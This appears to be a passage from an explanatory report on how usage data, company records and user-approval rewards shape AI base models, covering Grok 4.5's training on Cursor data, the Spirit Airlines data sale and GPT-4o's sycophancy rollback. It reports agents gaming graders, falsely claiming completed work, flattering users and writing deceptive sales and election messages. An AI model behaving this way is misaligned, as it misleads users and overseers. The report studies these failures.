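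Outside programming, two tests address weaknesses in Cursor's evidence. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day test, its developers compared the system with and without daily RL updates based on clicks, and the updates raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. The test isolates the effect of continuing to learn from users, though only on clicks and over ten days.

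*SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from their results. Over a much longer period, 160 days, it raised the number of successful sales by 4.7% in one Chinese province and 8.7% in another, though the smaller effect only just reached statistical significance. Each salesperson made one to three additional sales in that time. Sales are harder to inflate than clicks, but they don't show whether the buyers were satisfied later.

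All these figures come from the organisations that built the systems, and companies have a reason to publish their successes. In an early example, *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) claimed that training on users' behaviour improved the coding company Augment's model as much as doubling its size and using ten times as much fine-tuning data would have.

### Where the changes stay

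The evidence shows that use can change a product's model within hours, but it is much weaker on whether such changes reach other companies. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2, so the weight changes that Composer 2 acquired from its users didn't pass directly to its successor. Cursor can still reuse the records, rewards and tests, and a habit that Composer 2 learned could return through them. Other firms that build on Kimi K2.5 don't receive Composer's changes, because Cursor changes only its own copy.

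Retraining can also give a product habits that don't depend on its instructions. Cassano says Composer still receives instructions, but he thinks it could use Cursor's tools without them.

Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Each would learn from a smaller group of users, so an organisation's habits could grow stronger because other users' habits wouldn't dilute them, but they would also be less likely to spread. The habits of Cursor's users can reach other firms only if another developer trains on Cursor's records or Composer's outputs, as happened with Grok 4.5, which was trained partly on Cursor's usage data.

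## Cursor's usage data in the training of Grok 4.5

Grok is a family of general-purpose models from SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was trained partly on usage data from Cursor, a successful downstream firm. It is the clearest known case of such a firm's usage data being used to train a foundation model that unrelated companies can build on. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor about five weeks after the release.

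### From partnership to purchase

Cursor grew by selling a coding tool that ran largely on other companies' models. It released Composer, its first agentic coding model, only in late 2025. Sacra's investor research report *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* estimates that Cursor's annualised revenue had reached $4 billion by May 2026. It also describes Cursor's reliance on Anthropic and OpenAI as a weakness, because both companies supplied it with models and competed with it.

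SpaceX had plenty of computing power, but Grok lagged behind its rivals at writing code. In April 2026, SpaceX and Cursor agreed to train models together. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026), SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. Cursor dropped a $2 billion funding round because of the deal.

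Cursor said it entered the partnership because it was short of computing power, and didn't mention data. In *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, the blogger onyxdigital found a fuller description in SpaceX's quarterly report. SpaceX would supply the chips, and the companies would improve existing models, including Grok, and develop new ones.

SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* reports that Musk had by then claimed that newer versions of Grok improved after training on "a lot" of Cursor data. Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, and the purchase closed on August 14. In December, SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build, a name it already used for its own coding agent. "Cursor" here refers to both the tool and the company.

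### What the companies trained on

According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which gives the most detail about the data, training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" that record how users interact with codebases and software tools. The model could learn from exchanges between programmers and agents as well as from existing software. The companies added science and engineering problems, research papers and other office work because they wanted a broader model than Composer 2.5, which specialises in code.

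SpaceXAI mentions the same data in a footnote to its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), where it writes that the model received "supplemental training" on "anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve its coding and its work as an agent. Supplemental training appears to be SpaceXAI's name for mid-training. Trillions of tokens would be a lot for that stage, compared with the K2 Team's total of about 1.9 trillion.

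SpaceXAI gives the total training text for Grok 4.5 only as "more than 10 trillion" tokens, so Cursor's share can't be calculated. Even a small share could have had a large effect on how Grok behaves as a coding agent, because ordinary pretraining data contains few recordings of agents at work.

Grok 4.5 inherited nothing directly from Composer's weights, because Cursor had built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and SpaceXAI declared Grok 4.5 a new model. This makes the case close to strict Lamarckian inheritance, since whatever Grok learned from the Cursor sessions began as behaviour in a deployed product and entered a different model's weights through records of that behaviour.

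The behaviour in Cursor's data had several sources, however. Programmers bring their own ways of working, their employers have coding rules, and Cursor supplies the agent's instructions and tools. Cursor also offered third-party models alongside its own, Composer. If Grok picked up a habit from a session in which Claude did the work, the habit came from Anthropic by way of Cursor. Cursor hasn't said which agents' sessions it included.

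Large groups of agents also built, tested and refined reinforcement learning environments after Cursor's engineers specified a problem and a way to verify the solution. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and calls this one way it used its previous model to speed up work on the next. The older model could therefore influence Grok without supplying any text for it to imitate. If the agents missed a fault in an environment, Grok could earn rewards for exploiting it.

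### Whose sessions they were

Neither company has said publicly which customers' sessions went into Grok 4.5. According to the blogger onyxdigital, Cursor claims more than 50,000 companies as customers, including 64% of the Fortune 500. Onyxdigital found nothing in SpaceX's filings about whether the data came from paying businesses, whether it included private code or only records of editing, or whether users could opt out. Cursor's terms of service from April 2026 might cover some of this, but onyxdigital had not obtained them.

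Whether the data included business accounts affects what Grok could have learned from it. If Larkline's programmers used Cursor to rewrite their agent's instructions, a recording of that session would contain the instructions, even if Larkline's contract with its model developer kept every phone call out of training. If Cursor left out business accounts, the data would instead reflect the habits of hobbyists, freelancers and employees with personal subscriptions. Grok would then have learned very little from the successful companies that use Cursor, although it would still have learned from the use of a successful coding tool.

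Anonymizing the data protects the people in a session by removing names and account numbers. But it leaves a record of how the agent worked, which could pass on a trait to a model trained on the data.

The summaries that EU law requires add little. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated the day of the July launch, confirms that xAI used user data and private data from third parties. It doesn't name Cursor, and the only user data it describes in detail are interactions with Grok. A version from August names Cursor's data, but only for the extra training that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6.

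In the week after the launch, a security researcher found that SpaceXAI's own earlier coding agent, Grok Build, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company promised to delete everything users had uploaded. The incident did not involve Cursor, and Axios does not report that SpaceXAI had trained on the uploads.

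### The codebase that got in by accident

In its launch post for Grok 4.5, Cursor also disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had entered the training data by mistake. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor's engineers. A model that has already seen the code has less to work out and may have seen some of the solutions. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear, left the benchmark out of its published results, and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

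This is the most specific evidence in the case that material from one firm changed a model's performance, but it has nothing to do with selection by success. The snapshot was included because Cursor was a training partner and someone failed to filter it out, so a struggling partner's code would have had the same effect. The model also gained knowledge of a particular program rather than a way of behaving, which a clinic that uses Grok to book appointments would never notice.

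Removing the snapshot from future data doesn't remove its effect from existing weights. The August version of SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tune of Grok 4.5. If so, Grok 4.6 started with whatever its predecessor had learned from Cursor's code. The model card for Grok 4.6 is less clear, because it describes pretraining followed by a longer supplemental run than before. SpaceXAI may have repeated that run from an earlier version of the weights, in which case the snapshot would still affect Grok 4.6 only if it had entered training before that point.

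The benchmark results are consistent with a lasting advantage but don't prove one. At its highest effort setting, Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% on CursorBench 3.2, more than any other model tested, and 67% on DeepSWE, a coding test that an outside company ran, behind four rival models. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that on CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 40.4% at a lower effort setting, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7%.

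The leaked code could explain why Grok 4.6 did so well on the older version of Cursor's benchmark, but the newer version also has longer tasks, which may suit Grok less. Grok may also have learned to work with Cursor's tools from millions of recorded steps, and CursorBench 3.2 uses those same tools. That would be a real skill the model gained from a product's usage data. Cursor could separate these explanations by testing Grok on the same unfamiliar code twice, first with Cursor's tools and then with another developer's.

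### The line from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7

Cursor and SpaceXAI released two more models within eleven weeks, and each passed on traits by a different combination of routes.

| Model | Release (2026) | Starting point | Disclosed link to Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | New model | Trillions of tokens of usage data, plus the codebase by accident |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | Grok 4.5 | Usage data again, plus demonstrations written by Grok 4.5 |
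| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | New, larger base | Joint training |

Grok 4.5 could pass habits on to Grok 4.6 through both weights and data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* explains that the companies had Grok 4.5 write new demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, covering science, software and office work, and then used other models to screen out the faulty ones. A habit that Grok 4.5 had learned from programmers could reappear in a demonstration about a spreadsheet, where people would be unlikely to trace it to a coding tool. The screening would remove the habit only if the checks counted it as a fault.

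Grok 4.7 has a new base, so it couldn't inherit Grok 4.6's weights in the ordinary way. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer RL run on tasks that take many hours, but it doesn't mention usage data. The companies also trained Grok 4.7 to work with the software around Grok Bot, another SpaceXAI product. That training explains why the model works well there without any appeal to inheritance.

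SpaceX's ownership also made other company data available for training. IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Musk's July statement that SpaceX would use its engineering data for the supplemental training of a Grok model with about two trillion parameters. The training would exclude material under US arms export controls. The report names Grok 4.6 as the likely model, but SpaceXAI gives that family's size as 1.5 trillion parameters, so the statement fits the larger Grok 4.7 better. SpaceX's data is available to Grok because both have the same owner, rather than because SpaceX is commercially successful.

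### Which behaviour could have passed on

Working habits are the traits most likely to pass from coding sessions to a model trained on them. These include how many files an agent reads before editing, whether it runs tests after each change or only at the end, whether it asks about unclear requests or guesses, and whether it accurately reports what it has finished. If the trillions of tokens included sessions from when Composer asked too many questions, Grok 4.5 could have picked up the same habit.

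SpaceXAI's FalseClaimBench compares what an agent says it did with the final state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true in 84% of cases, against 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Training on real Cursor sessions might teach a model to report honestly, because programmers soon notice a missing fix. But SpaceXAI gives no score for an earlier Grok, so the result can't show whether Grok 4.5 improved or whether Cursor's data was the reason. The model card for Grok 4.6 doesn't include this test.

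It does repeat several others, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists both models' results. Lower is better in every row.

| Behaviour | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in answers | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Dishonesty under pressure to lie | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |

Three of the four got slightly worse after a second round of training on Cursor's data. The companies also changed the optimiser, the demonstrations and the RL tasks, so any of these could have caused the decline. The differences are small, and the card gives no margins of error for them.

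The sycophancy test also measures only whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user supplies a wrong one. Programmers tend to keep edits that follow their plan, so a model trained on their usage data could learn to go along with a badly designed program and still pass the test.

According to handyai's *Model Drop*, the outside testing company Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 54% for Grok 4.5, up from 25% for the previous Grok. SpaceXAI's own figure was under 1%, so the two tests must count different things. One possible explanation for the rise is training on Cursor sessions, in which agents are expected to produce something. But Grok 4.5 differed from its predecessor in much more than Cursor's data.

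Cursor also noticed that Grok 4.6 had begun to test and check its own work more often on long tasks, but gives no figures. The change could come from programmers who ask for tests, from the demonstrations, or from RL on problems where checking helps.

### How well the case fits the argument

This case best supports the third of the five premises behind inheritance from successful firms, that thriving firms supply more of the training material. A coding tool with few users could not have collected trillions of tokens of interactions, and SpaceX would probably not have offered $60 billion for it. But one developer's deal with one firm is too little evidence to establish how success and shares of the data are related in general. It is also impossible to tell from the price how much SpaceX paid for data and how much for customers, revenue and staff.

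The last premise, that every firm building on the next model receives its traits, also holds up fairly well. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.5 through its own API and through services such as Cloudflare and Snowflake, and offers it in add-ins for Word and Excel, so a firm that has never used Cursor can still use a model trained on Cursor's usage data. Firms that build on Claude or GPT receive none of Grok's traits unless the developers of those models train on Grok's output.

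The link between Cursor's habits and its success is much weaker. Cursor became popular well before it had its own agentic model. Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used. Training on recorded coding sessions can't give a model that advantage.

Grok probably picked up behavioural traits from Cursor's sessions, but this has not been measured. To measure it, SpaceXAI would have to train the same model twice, once with those sessions and once with an equal amount of other coding data, and compare how often each version asks questions, runs tests or overstates its work. A small model would be enough for a first attempt. To find out whether Cursor's commercial success matters, SpaceXAI would need a third version trained on sessions from a coding tool that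 failed. Musk's remark that Grok improved suggests that someone at the company has compared models, but neither firm has published such a test.

The purchase makes later models less useful as evidence. When the companies trained Grok 4.5, Cursor was still a separate firm, though SpaceX had an option to buy it and then agreed to do so. Since August, Cursor's sessions have been SpaceX's own product data, much as ChatGPT conversations are OpenAI's. The data may also become less varied. If Anthropic or OpenAI stops supplying models to a tool that now carries a rival's name, more of its sessions will use Grok, and future Grok models will learn more from earlier versions and less from competing models.

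## Training tasks built from company records and customers' work

SpaceX got Cursor's usage data by partnering with Cursor and then buying the company. A developer can also buy the records of a company that has closed, or pay specialists to invent a company, and use the material to build an RL environment where the model practises office work inside a simulated company.

### From company records to scored tasks

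Mercor, which sells reinforcement learning environments, divides them into three parts, as its chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. The "world" contains the messages, documents and spreadsheets that a real company or project would have. The "apps" are working copies of office software, such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365. The third part is the tasks, each of which has an instruction and a way of scoring the result.

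Software is the easiest kind of record to convert into training tasks. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a common type of task. The builder copies a project as it was when some of its automatic tests failed, the agent tries to repair the code, and the grader reruns the tests. The builder also has to hide the project's later history, because the agent can look up the real fix there.

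Emails and support tickets rarely include a way to grade a model's work. Suppose a developer bought Larkline's records and wanted to turn an old cancellation request into a training task. It would set the customer's account back to the day of the request, hide everything that happened afterwards, and have another model play the caller. Someone would still have to decide what counts as success. The records show only that Larkline's agent delayed the cancellation. If the developer used that as the answer key, training would reinforce steering customers away from cancelling. With the same caller, account and software, an answer key written by an outside expert might instead reward the model for closing the account at the first request.

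*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) shows how expert scoring works. It comes from Surge AI, another seller of training data. The model works at the support desk of a fictional online shop for computer parts and has 23 tools for working with more than 2,500 customers, orders, warranties and other items. For each task, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that might include pointing out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. The model attempts each task 16 times, each in a separate copy of the shop, and another model checks each final reply against the rubric. The reward is the share of criteria met, so a reply that meets seven out of ten earns 0.7.

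After training on 1,000 of these tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 new ones, up from 25.4%. It also did better on three outside tests, including one of retail customer service. Since the shop was fictional, these gains show that a model can learn useful office skills without any real company's records. Mehta and colleagues didn't test whether real records would have worked better.

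Code can grade an agent's answers when a program generates the company's records, because the program also has the right answers. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a program to create a company's tickets, chats and documents. In one task, the chats include false messages that a solved support ticket has been reopened, and the grading code compares the agent's answer with both the true status and the false one.

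Other environments are partly real and partly invented. According to Foody, lawyers from large firms write scenarios based on projects they worked on and outline the accompanying emails and files, which AI models help fill in. A successful law firm's way of working can thus enter training through its lawyers' memories, without any of its documents. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a Wired report that OpenAI asked contractors to submit real work from past and current jobs, together with the request that led to it. OpenAI gave them a tool for removing confidential details.

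### What a model could learn about organisations

Removing names from a company's records leaves its know-how in them, as with Cursor's anonymized sessions. The lawyer Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, gives the example of a manufacturer that shares twenty years of equipment-failure reports. A model could still learn which faults the manufacturer takes seriously, which repairs worked, and which signs precede a breakdown. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak", because competitors who use the model could benefit from these lessons without seeing the reports.

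Records could also teach a model how people in companies treat rules and each other. Old messages show who can approve an exception, when staff consult a manager, and how long they let a complaint wait. A model that learned to imitate such messages could also pick up bad habits, such as blaming a supplier for a delay the company caused.

In RL, the records only provide the setting, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Corecraft scores agents partly on whether they apply the shop's policies correctly. If varied training does favour habits that raise scores everywhere, a model trained in many companies with different policies would learn to follow each company's own policy. It might then be more willing to steer callers if Larkline's rules required it, and just as willing to cancel appointments at once if the clinic's rules did.

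A careless scoring rule could teach an agent to cheat. If the grader checks only the agent's final message, the agent can earn the reward for a refund by reporting one that it never issued. The people Barber and Denain consulted said resistance to this kind of cheating is the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes many rounds of checking. Mercor has a model attempt a task about ten times, then uses software and human reviewers to check that the scores match the task's purpose.

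Developers also collect successful attempts at tasks in these environments and train models to imitate them, during mid-training or supervised fine-tuning. The attempts reflect the habits of the older model that made them, so the new model could learn more from that model than from the company whose records were used to build the environment.

Models probably learn little about working with colleagues from today's training environments. Foody says most people estimate that 60% to 70% of their tasks at work involve other people, and he guesses that about 1% of AI tests measure how well models do such tasks. Mercor plans to add simulated coworkers.

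### The trade in failed firms' records

*MiniCorp* (2026) presents a simulated online retailer, run entirely by agents, as a source of training data, on the grounds that records of real companies over long periods are scarce, expensive and often restricted for privacy. Companies still in business may also withhold their records to protect their know-how, whereas a bankrupt company may sell its records to pay creditors.

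Spirit Airlines, an American carrier, stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won an auction for the airline's business data with a $10 million bid. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Google said the data could help improve its products and AI models (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*), but it hasn't named a model.

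PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, went through the list of assets that Spirit filed in August:

| Records | Amount | In the August sale terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million, from 80,000 accounts | Yes |
| Microsoft Teams records | 500 million | Yes |
| Spirit's own software | 516 projects, about 30 million lines of code | Yes |
| IT support tickets | 667,563 | Yes |
| Employee records | 175,658 people | Yes, though later terms removed some |
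| Customer profiles | 97.5 million | No |
| Customer service chats | 15.8 million | No |
| Recorded customer calls | 30.9 million | No |

The list also included maintenance and crew schedules, board presentations, legal files and more than seven billion observations of competitors' fares. The links between these records may be worth more than any single record. The aviation magazine Airways reports in *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* that the process for removing personal details is meant to preserve those links. An email about a late flight might still be linked to the repair that delayed it and the crew who had to wait. A developer could use these links to build a task that involves several departments.

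Spirit's employees had not agreed to any of this. In a letter published in October by Rep. Hoyle's office (2026), members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to leave out payroll records, timecards, training records and any emails or chats containing information about flight attendants. In the final terms, Google agreed to exclude only medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. A contractor must remove personal details from the rest before Google receives it, and an independent reviewer must check the contractor's assessment of the remaining risk. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* that Google must also process the data in a secure environment and may not try to identify anyone in it.

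These limits are meant to protect people, but they also reduce what a model can learn about the airline. A model trained without the calls and chats would learn how staff discussed passengers but very little about what staff said to them. Leaving out the safety and disciplinary files would also give it less information about how Spirit dealt with its own mistakes.

Smaller firms' records are also for sale. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, arranges for them to license their code, documents, emails and Slack messages after removing personal information. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* cites a Forbes report that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each.

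AI developers spend far more than this on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, though Gizmodo describes $1 billion as the maximum. The Information, which first reported those discussions, later wrote that the annualised revenue of Fleet, a startup that sells copies of popular office software for training AI, had grown from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year.

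Developers seem to pay mainly for the work of writing and scoring tasks, with the records a small part of the cost. Foody mentions a price of $2,000 for a complex legal task and says some developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At that price, the $10 million that Google paid for Spirit's data would buy 5,000 tasks, or about three days' supply. The real gap is probably smaller, because Foody is a seller describing the top of the market and Google also has to pay for removing personal details.

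Builders can sell one environment to several developers, so traits from one company's records could enter several competing base models. This is less likely with usage data that a single developer keeps to itself. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much.

### Whether failure now decides what passes on

Landymore, in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, asks whether a failed company's practices are the best preparation for succeeding in business. If failed firms supplied most of the records, the covariance in the Price equation between a firm's success and its share of the data would be negative.

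Suppose a thriving airline answers 80% of complaints within a day and a failed one answers 40%. The average is 60%, but if only the failed airline sells its records, the rate in the available data is 40%, so selection lowers it by 20 points. If the developer keeps only complaints that were answered within a day, every remaining example shows a timely reply, whichever airline it came from, though the failed airline supplies fewer of them.

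The scoring rule therefore matters more than whose records they are for behaviour that the developer scores or filters, but not for behaviour that nobody thought to score. If the failed airline's quick answers were also curt, a model that imitated them would learn to be curt.

Failure is also a poor guide to how well a company did its daily work. Spirit operated for 34 years, and many of its routines for repairing aircraft and scheduling crews were probably much like those of airlines that survived. It could leave 100 million emails only because it had once grown large, so among failed firms, those that succeeded longest may supply the most data. But the last part of such an archive shows a company running out of money, and a model trained on it could learn to put off suppliers or promise refunds that may never arrive.

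Successful companies also contribute to environments, though less visibly. OpenAI partners with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, and Anthropic partners with Benchling on biology work. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, but the details are private. The bias towards failed firms is clearest in complete archives of internal messages and may not hold for training tasks as a whole.

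### Choosing tasks from work that customers pay for

Successful firms can also influence training through what they buy. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The founder expected rapid growth in tasks from ordinary office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, because these tasks are both valuable and quantifiable.

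*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) explains that the builders of the training environment Corecraft chose an online shop's support desk partly because the work is economically significant and companies could use agents there with little extra effort. It also cites the survey *Measuring Agents in Production*, which found that customer support is among the most common uses of agents. Firms' existing use of AI thus helped to justify the choice of environment, though none of them had to hand over any records.

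Coding came early for a similar mix of reasons. Tests can check code automatically, and Barber and Denain point to a huge market for it. Mathematics is just as easy to check, but some of the people they consulted thought interest in it might be shrinking, while coding remained a major source of demand. One founder said this was because skills from maths tasks carry over less well to other work, so the market may only partly explain the difference.

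OpenAI's GDPval (2025) applies the idea to 44 occupations, chosen largely by total wages from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their work, and others in the same occupation compared the models' results with human ones without knowing which was which.

OpenAI presents GDPval as a test, not as training material, but a developer that wants a higher score has a reason to buy similar tasks. Mercor trained the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 professional tasks, which raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody uses GDPval as a selling point, saying the improvement carried over to it.

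Total wages measure what an economy pays for work, not how well employers are doing. An airline can employ thousands of people and still go bankrupt. A developer that follows GDPval therefore favours common, well-paid work over the methods of the most profitable firms.

Individual customers can show a developer more precisely what to work on. OpenAI collects evaluations that some firms agree to share, and it also places engineers at large customers to build agents with them. An engineer who sees an agent repeatedly fail to match invoices can describe the problem to colleagues, who can then write tasks with made-up invoices. The next model gets better at the work without training on any of the customer's documents.

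Some successful downstream firms pay for their own training tasks. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, works with Mercor on environments for legal work, and Foody says Mercor's custom data belongs exclusively to the customer who ordered it. Harvey's spending therefore improves its own models but doesn't directly improve the base model, so a developer that wants the same skill has to order its own tasks.

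Demand for customer service agents could likewise lead a developer to build a training environment for cancellation calls. Because companies rather than callers pay for these agents, a developer guided by revenue is more likely to reward the agent for keeping subscribers than for letting them cancel quickly.

The result could easily be mistaken for behavior inherited from Larkline. A model that offered a free month in Larkline's own wording would suggest training on Larkline's records or its agent's output, but a general reluctance to cancel would not.

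## User approval and sales as training signals

A developer can teach a model to please customers by rewarding it for what users like or buy, without using any firm's records. In April 2025, OpenAI used such a reward to train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the new version on April 25 and published two accounts of what followed. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

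The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each person. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A second reward can have this effect even if the first one stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a test of the update without the new reward, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

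The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they didn't name flattery as the problem. A small number of users also tried the model and liked it, which persuaded OpenAI to release it.

The user trial was a weak check on this particular change. It measured ratings, choices between two replies and how much people used the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

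By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the old weights.

Restoring old weights doesn't remove the conversations people had with the flattering version. If OpenAI later trained on those conversations, the flattery could return, especially if OpenAI gave more weight to replies with a thumbs-up. The two accounts don't cover what OpenAI did with them.

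OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block its release even when users in a trial like the model. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some models. In its first account, the company said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### What users' hearts rewarded

Meta's experiment with heart emojis gives clearer evidence about approval because its three chatbots differed only in the weight of that reward, but the results are fairly uncertain. Based on Han and colleagues' figures, the true increase behind the reported 28% was probably between 19% and 37%, and the increase for the version with the lower weight was probably between 1% and 19%.

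The most visible change was that the retrained chatbots sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so the reward mainly reflected what people enjoyed in emotional conversations. A developer that applied this reward to a whole base model would bring the same tone to tax forms and appointment bookings, unless other training counteracted it.

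Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as whether the user needed more help. Training on hearts would therefore probably make closing offers like the shopping assistant's rarer, while filtering for long conversations makes them more common, even though hearts and long conversations could both be taken as signs of success.

Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would come back. Users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. But people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more users. The trial of the retrained versions measured hearts but not retention.

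Users also tend not to reward refusals, even correct ones. Meta tried to filter out examples that would train the model not to refuse, but had little success and relied on a separate safety reward instead. In a test with harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies still rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both retrained versions.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Developers can also learn what people like from a public ranking. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A company that hosts its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model, so it gains training material as well as a score.

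Access to this material was very unequal. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million comparisons and estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

These shares reflect more than popularity with voters, because the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons on their busiest days, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The site also let a few companies test many unreleased versions at once, and Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

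To measure how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways and compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The first test used difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The second was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Wins on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
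| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at answering the kind of prompt Arena users write, but not at the exam. Some of the improvement may be real skill, and some may come from a style the judge prefers. The experiment doesn't show that OpenAI or Google trained on Arena data, although Singh and colleagues think developers probably use it. Researchers at Cohere, which competes with both companies and enters its own models on the site, led the study.

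A company can also benefit without training on the data, by testing several versions and releasing the one with the most votes. Part of the advantage is luck, since two identical copies of a model that Cohere entered scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. If the higher-scoring version also has a chattier style, releasing it brings that style to every firm that builds on the model.

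The voters aren't typical customers either. Many are software developers who like to test models with puzzles, and few are likely to be making an ordinary customer request, such as cancelling a gym membership. Their votes are therefore weak evidence about how a base model should behave at Larkline or at the clinic.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

This evidence from real users doesn't show whether rewarding a model for sales would teach it to deceive, but researchers can test that more freely on simulated people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

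For each task, the models trained on 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles, and the researchers tested them on 1,024 others. For example, a model wrote two messages about the same product, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities who chose between them. The model then trained on the message that most customers preferred. In a second method, which generally worked better, it also learned to predict the customers' comments.

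Another model compared each message with its source and flagged claims that misrepresented the product or spread disinformation. The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
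| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
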